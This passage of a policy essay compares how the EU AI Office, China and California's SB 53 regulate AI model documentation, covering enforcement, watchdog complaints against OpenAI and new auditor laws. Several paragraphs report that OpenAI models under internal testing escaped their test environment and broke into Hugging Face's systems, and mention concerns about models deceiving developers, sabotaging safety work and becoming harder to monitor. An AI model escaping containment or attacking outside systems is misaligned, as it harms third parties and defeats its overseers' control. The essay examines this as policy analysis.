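The drawback is that the same regulator then has to interpret what they wrote. In October 2026 it published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of one of the Code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The study includes a detailed checklist for a single measure. Similarly, the GovAI brief includes a rubric for scoring the description of intended behaviour. Loose requirements can become fixed fields this way, without anyone amending the Code.

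China also directs its documentation to the state, and it prescribes some of the tests. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical document from February 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should refuse. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their files, so outsiders can't check the results. China's system shows that a government can prescribe tests and pass marks for language models, though these tests mainly concern forbidden content, including political content.

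### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026) reports that fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The accuracy of Mitchell and colleagues' voluntary card depended on the writer's integrity, whereas the form is also backed by these penalties.

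The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have their documentation drafted. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests to leading developers covered model security, outside testers' access and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies, including some that had not published their training data summaries, received questions about copyright. The AI Office also opened a channel for downstream providers to report inadequate documentation, which matters because they are the only readers who should receive parts of the form automatically.

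OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first serious test, after their models broke into outside organizations' systems during the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the AI Office sent the requests because the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient in its view. Both companies received requests even though they had signed the Code.

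By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had raised that last concern in its public card for GPT-6 Astra. The Model Documentation Form has no field for any of these subjects. The AI Office could ask about them because its powers extend beyond the form, and public disclosure may have helped it know what to ask.

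*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If that exemption applies, a documentation duty that begins when a model reaches the market will not cover some of the most serious events.

Staffing is the other weakness. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, and the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. They have some help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10 and was testing both. But in November, three civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on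 what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

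## California's SB 53: a required public report without a fixed format

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but it lets them choose the format. The EU took roughly the opposite approach by fixing the fields of a form that the public has no right to see.

### What the statute requires

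AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the full text of SB 53 as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model includes computing used for any later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

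| Document | Who owes it | When | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report: seven basic items | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Transparency report: four risk summaries | Large developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
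| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

The seven basic items are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. All seven could fit on half a page, and none concerns testing.

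Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own framework. The Act defines catastrophic risk as only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A report can therefore leave out social bias, privacy and training data. It can also state that no outside evaluator took part, because the law requires developers to disclose outside testing but doesn't require them to arrange it.

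Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a release a preview doesn't postpone the report, so Google could not now leave a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro undocumented for weeks. The rule on updates is looser, because a "substantially modified" model needs a new report but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework. A dispute like the one over Deep Think could therefore easily happen again.

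Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Allowing redaction mostly answers the objection in R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. But the Act doesn't require developers to send the state an unredacted copy, so officials may not know what a developer removed. Developers do send the state their summaries of internal risks in confidence, and the public can't obtain these through a records request.

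Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The EU can fine developers far more. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish the seven basic items, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't.

The Act's opening findings state that some developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent or sufficient, and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act does make reporting mandatory, and it addresses objectivity by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But it standardizes only the list of topics. A system card that covers them counts as the transparency report, whatever its order, length, tests or units. No agency has the power to issue a template. From 2027 the state's Department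 of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and developer, but not whether to update the contents of the report.

### Where the law came from

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He then convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in its analysis.

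Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Among other changes, they removed a requirement for outside audits.

Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying that it made existing good practice compulsory, so that companies couldn't quietly drop it under competitive pressure, while leaving them free to choose their safety measures. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Google didn't endorse the bill, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google supports, opposed it. Opponents mainly complained that each state would write different rules. That is a better argument against a fixed state format than against SB 53, because one system card can cover several lists of topics but can't follow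 several conflicting templates.

### The first year

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, which makes the rules in those frameworks legal duties. Companies therefore have to decide which of their promises should be enforceable.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sets capability tiers for each. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic expects it to go beyond legal requirements or differ from them in places. Keeping the two documents separate lets the company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine whenever it falls short, but anyone reading an Anthropic card now has to work out which commitments are binding.

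Within weeks, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law. In February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

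OpenAI's reply is weaker than it first appears. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the original wording ambiguous. Still, OpenAI had published its interpretation and the basis for its decision, so outsiders could challenge both.

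The second complaint, in September, is harder to answer. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. As Forlini reported, it commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any category.

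OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The cards gave results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "Critical" cyber rating. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, which was one of the four categories OpenAI had promised to rate. Astra's card addresses the subject in a whole chapter on how well people can monitor the model, but it doesn't give the rating. If OpenAI's framework says what Forlini reports, I think the Midas Project has the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on it.

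Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation into a different matter, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and in late September he served a subpoena on the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

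### The incident the law missed

The Hugging Face hack exposed a larger gap in SB 53 than either complaint identified. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's finding that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

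This is because the law's definitions of a "critical safety incident" mostly require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law also did not yet require a transparency report, because OpenAI had not deployed the models. The confidential summaries cover internal use, but they describe a company's risk assessments and can arrive three months apart.

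Wiener called the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face hack, but a narrow definition based on one incident could easily fail to cover the next one.

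### Would fixed fields have settled the disputes?

A fixed field for each risk category would probably have prevented the dispute over risk tiers, because OpenAI would have had to enter a tier or leave an obvious blank. California could require each developer to list every rating its own framework calls for, with the result and the reason for any omission. The state wouldn't need to choose the categories or write any tests.

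It would have done less for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had already disclosed its reasoning and the argument was about what OpenAI's rule meant and whether proxy tests were good enough. SB 53 gives a company up to 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. A more useful amendment would require the company to publish any change or clarification before releasing a model that depends on it.

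Both cases also show that companies have an incentive to write vague frameworks. OpenAI faces the second complaint because its framework made a specific promise. A company that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If regulators begin to enforce the law strictly without specifying what frameworks must contain, cautious lawyers will advise companies to write vaguer ones. A minimum set of required fields would limit how vague they could be.

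Defenders of SB 53 think its flexibility is worth this drawback. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticized SB 1047 but praised the restraint of SB 53's drafters. He later served in the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, and has since joined OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues write that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can then use to write better rules. John Bailey similarly argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

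Critics reply that disclosure is of limited use if nobody checks it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough". The law's first year largely supports the warning about enforcement, since a small nonprofit brought both complaints by comparing public documents.

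Defenders of flexible contents are right that tests go out of date quickly. Their argument is much less convincing against required fields for a model's risk rating, the threshold for the next rating and the exact version tested, because those facts will matter whichever tests developers use. Flexible contents also undermine the defenders' own goal, because lawmakers will struggle to learn from evidence that each company reports differently.

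### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have built on California's law. New York first designed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act separately, but amended it in March 2026 to match SB 53 closely, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *The new frontier*. The RAISE Act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 and, as Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, an oversight office. Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices. Dunne describes this as the first such legal requirement in the United States and thinks many developers will follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

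Congress has considered a more standardized approach. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in December 2023, would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and how their models work. The agency could have turned those standards into fixed public fields and updated them without new legislation, a process SB 53 lacks. That Congress did not pass the bill.

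A newer proposal relies more on outside checks. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Dunne, it would require developers to report safety measures and incidents to a federal centre, which would license independent organizations to audit the developers. It would override other state laws on the subject.

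The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI without offering an equivalent federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December, an executive order threatened states with the loss of federal funding. Dunne says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow their laws, but it didn't stop California, New York or Illinois. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), Bonta and 23 other attorneys general also opposed an attempt to override state laws through the Federal Communications Commission.

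Federal preemption could help or hurt standardization. One federal format would serve readers better than several state formats, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. But if a federal law overrode the states without requiring a public report, cards would be voluntary again.

### Who checks the reports

In September 2026 California took a first step towards outside checking with two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, Xinhua reports, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own regime before national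 and international standards were ready.

Neither law makes a developer's system card more reliable yet. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an approved organization or undergo an audit. Each organization proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, so two auditors might assess the same model in ways that readers cannot compare. The company under review can also pay its auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

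An earlier, more ambitious draft would have created a state commission to publish common standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The same analysis reports that Anthropic, which had praised SB 53 for its flexibility, now wants stricter rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for going "beyond transparency" to compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with powers to block a dangerous release. Anthropic also proposed that independent evaluators receive unredacted system cards and risk reports, then publish a review of whether the risk report was adequate and its redactions were justified. Of these proposals, this one would do the most to fix SB 53's weakness, because someone other than the developer would know what the public version left out.

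The White House has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, for controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dated commitments also don't include publishing the auditors' findings.
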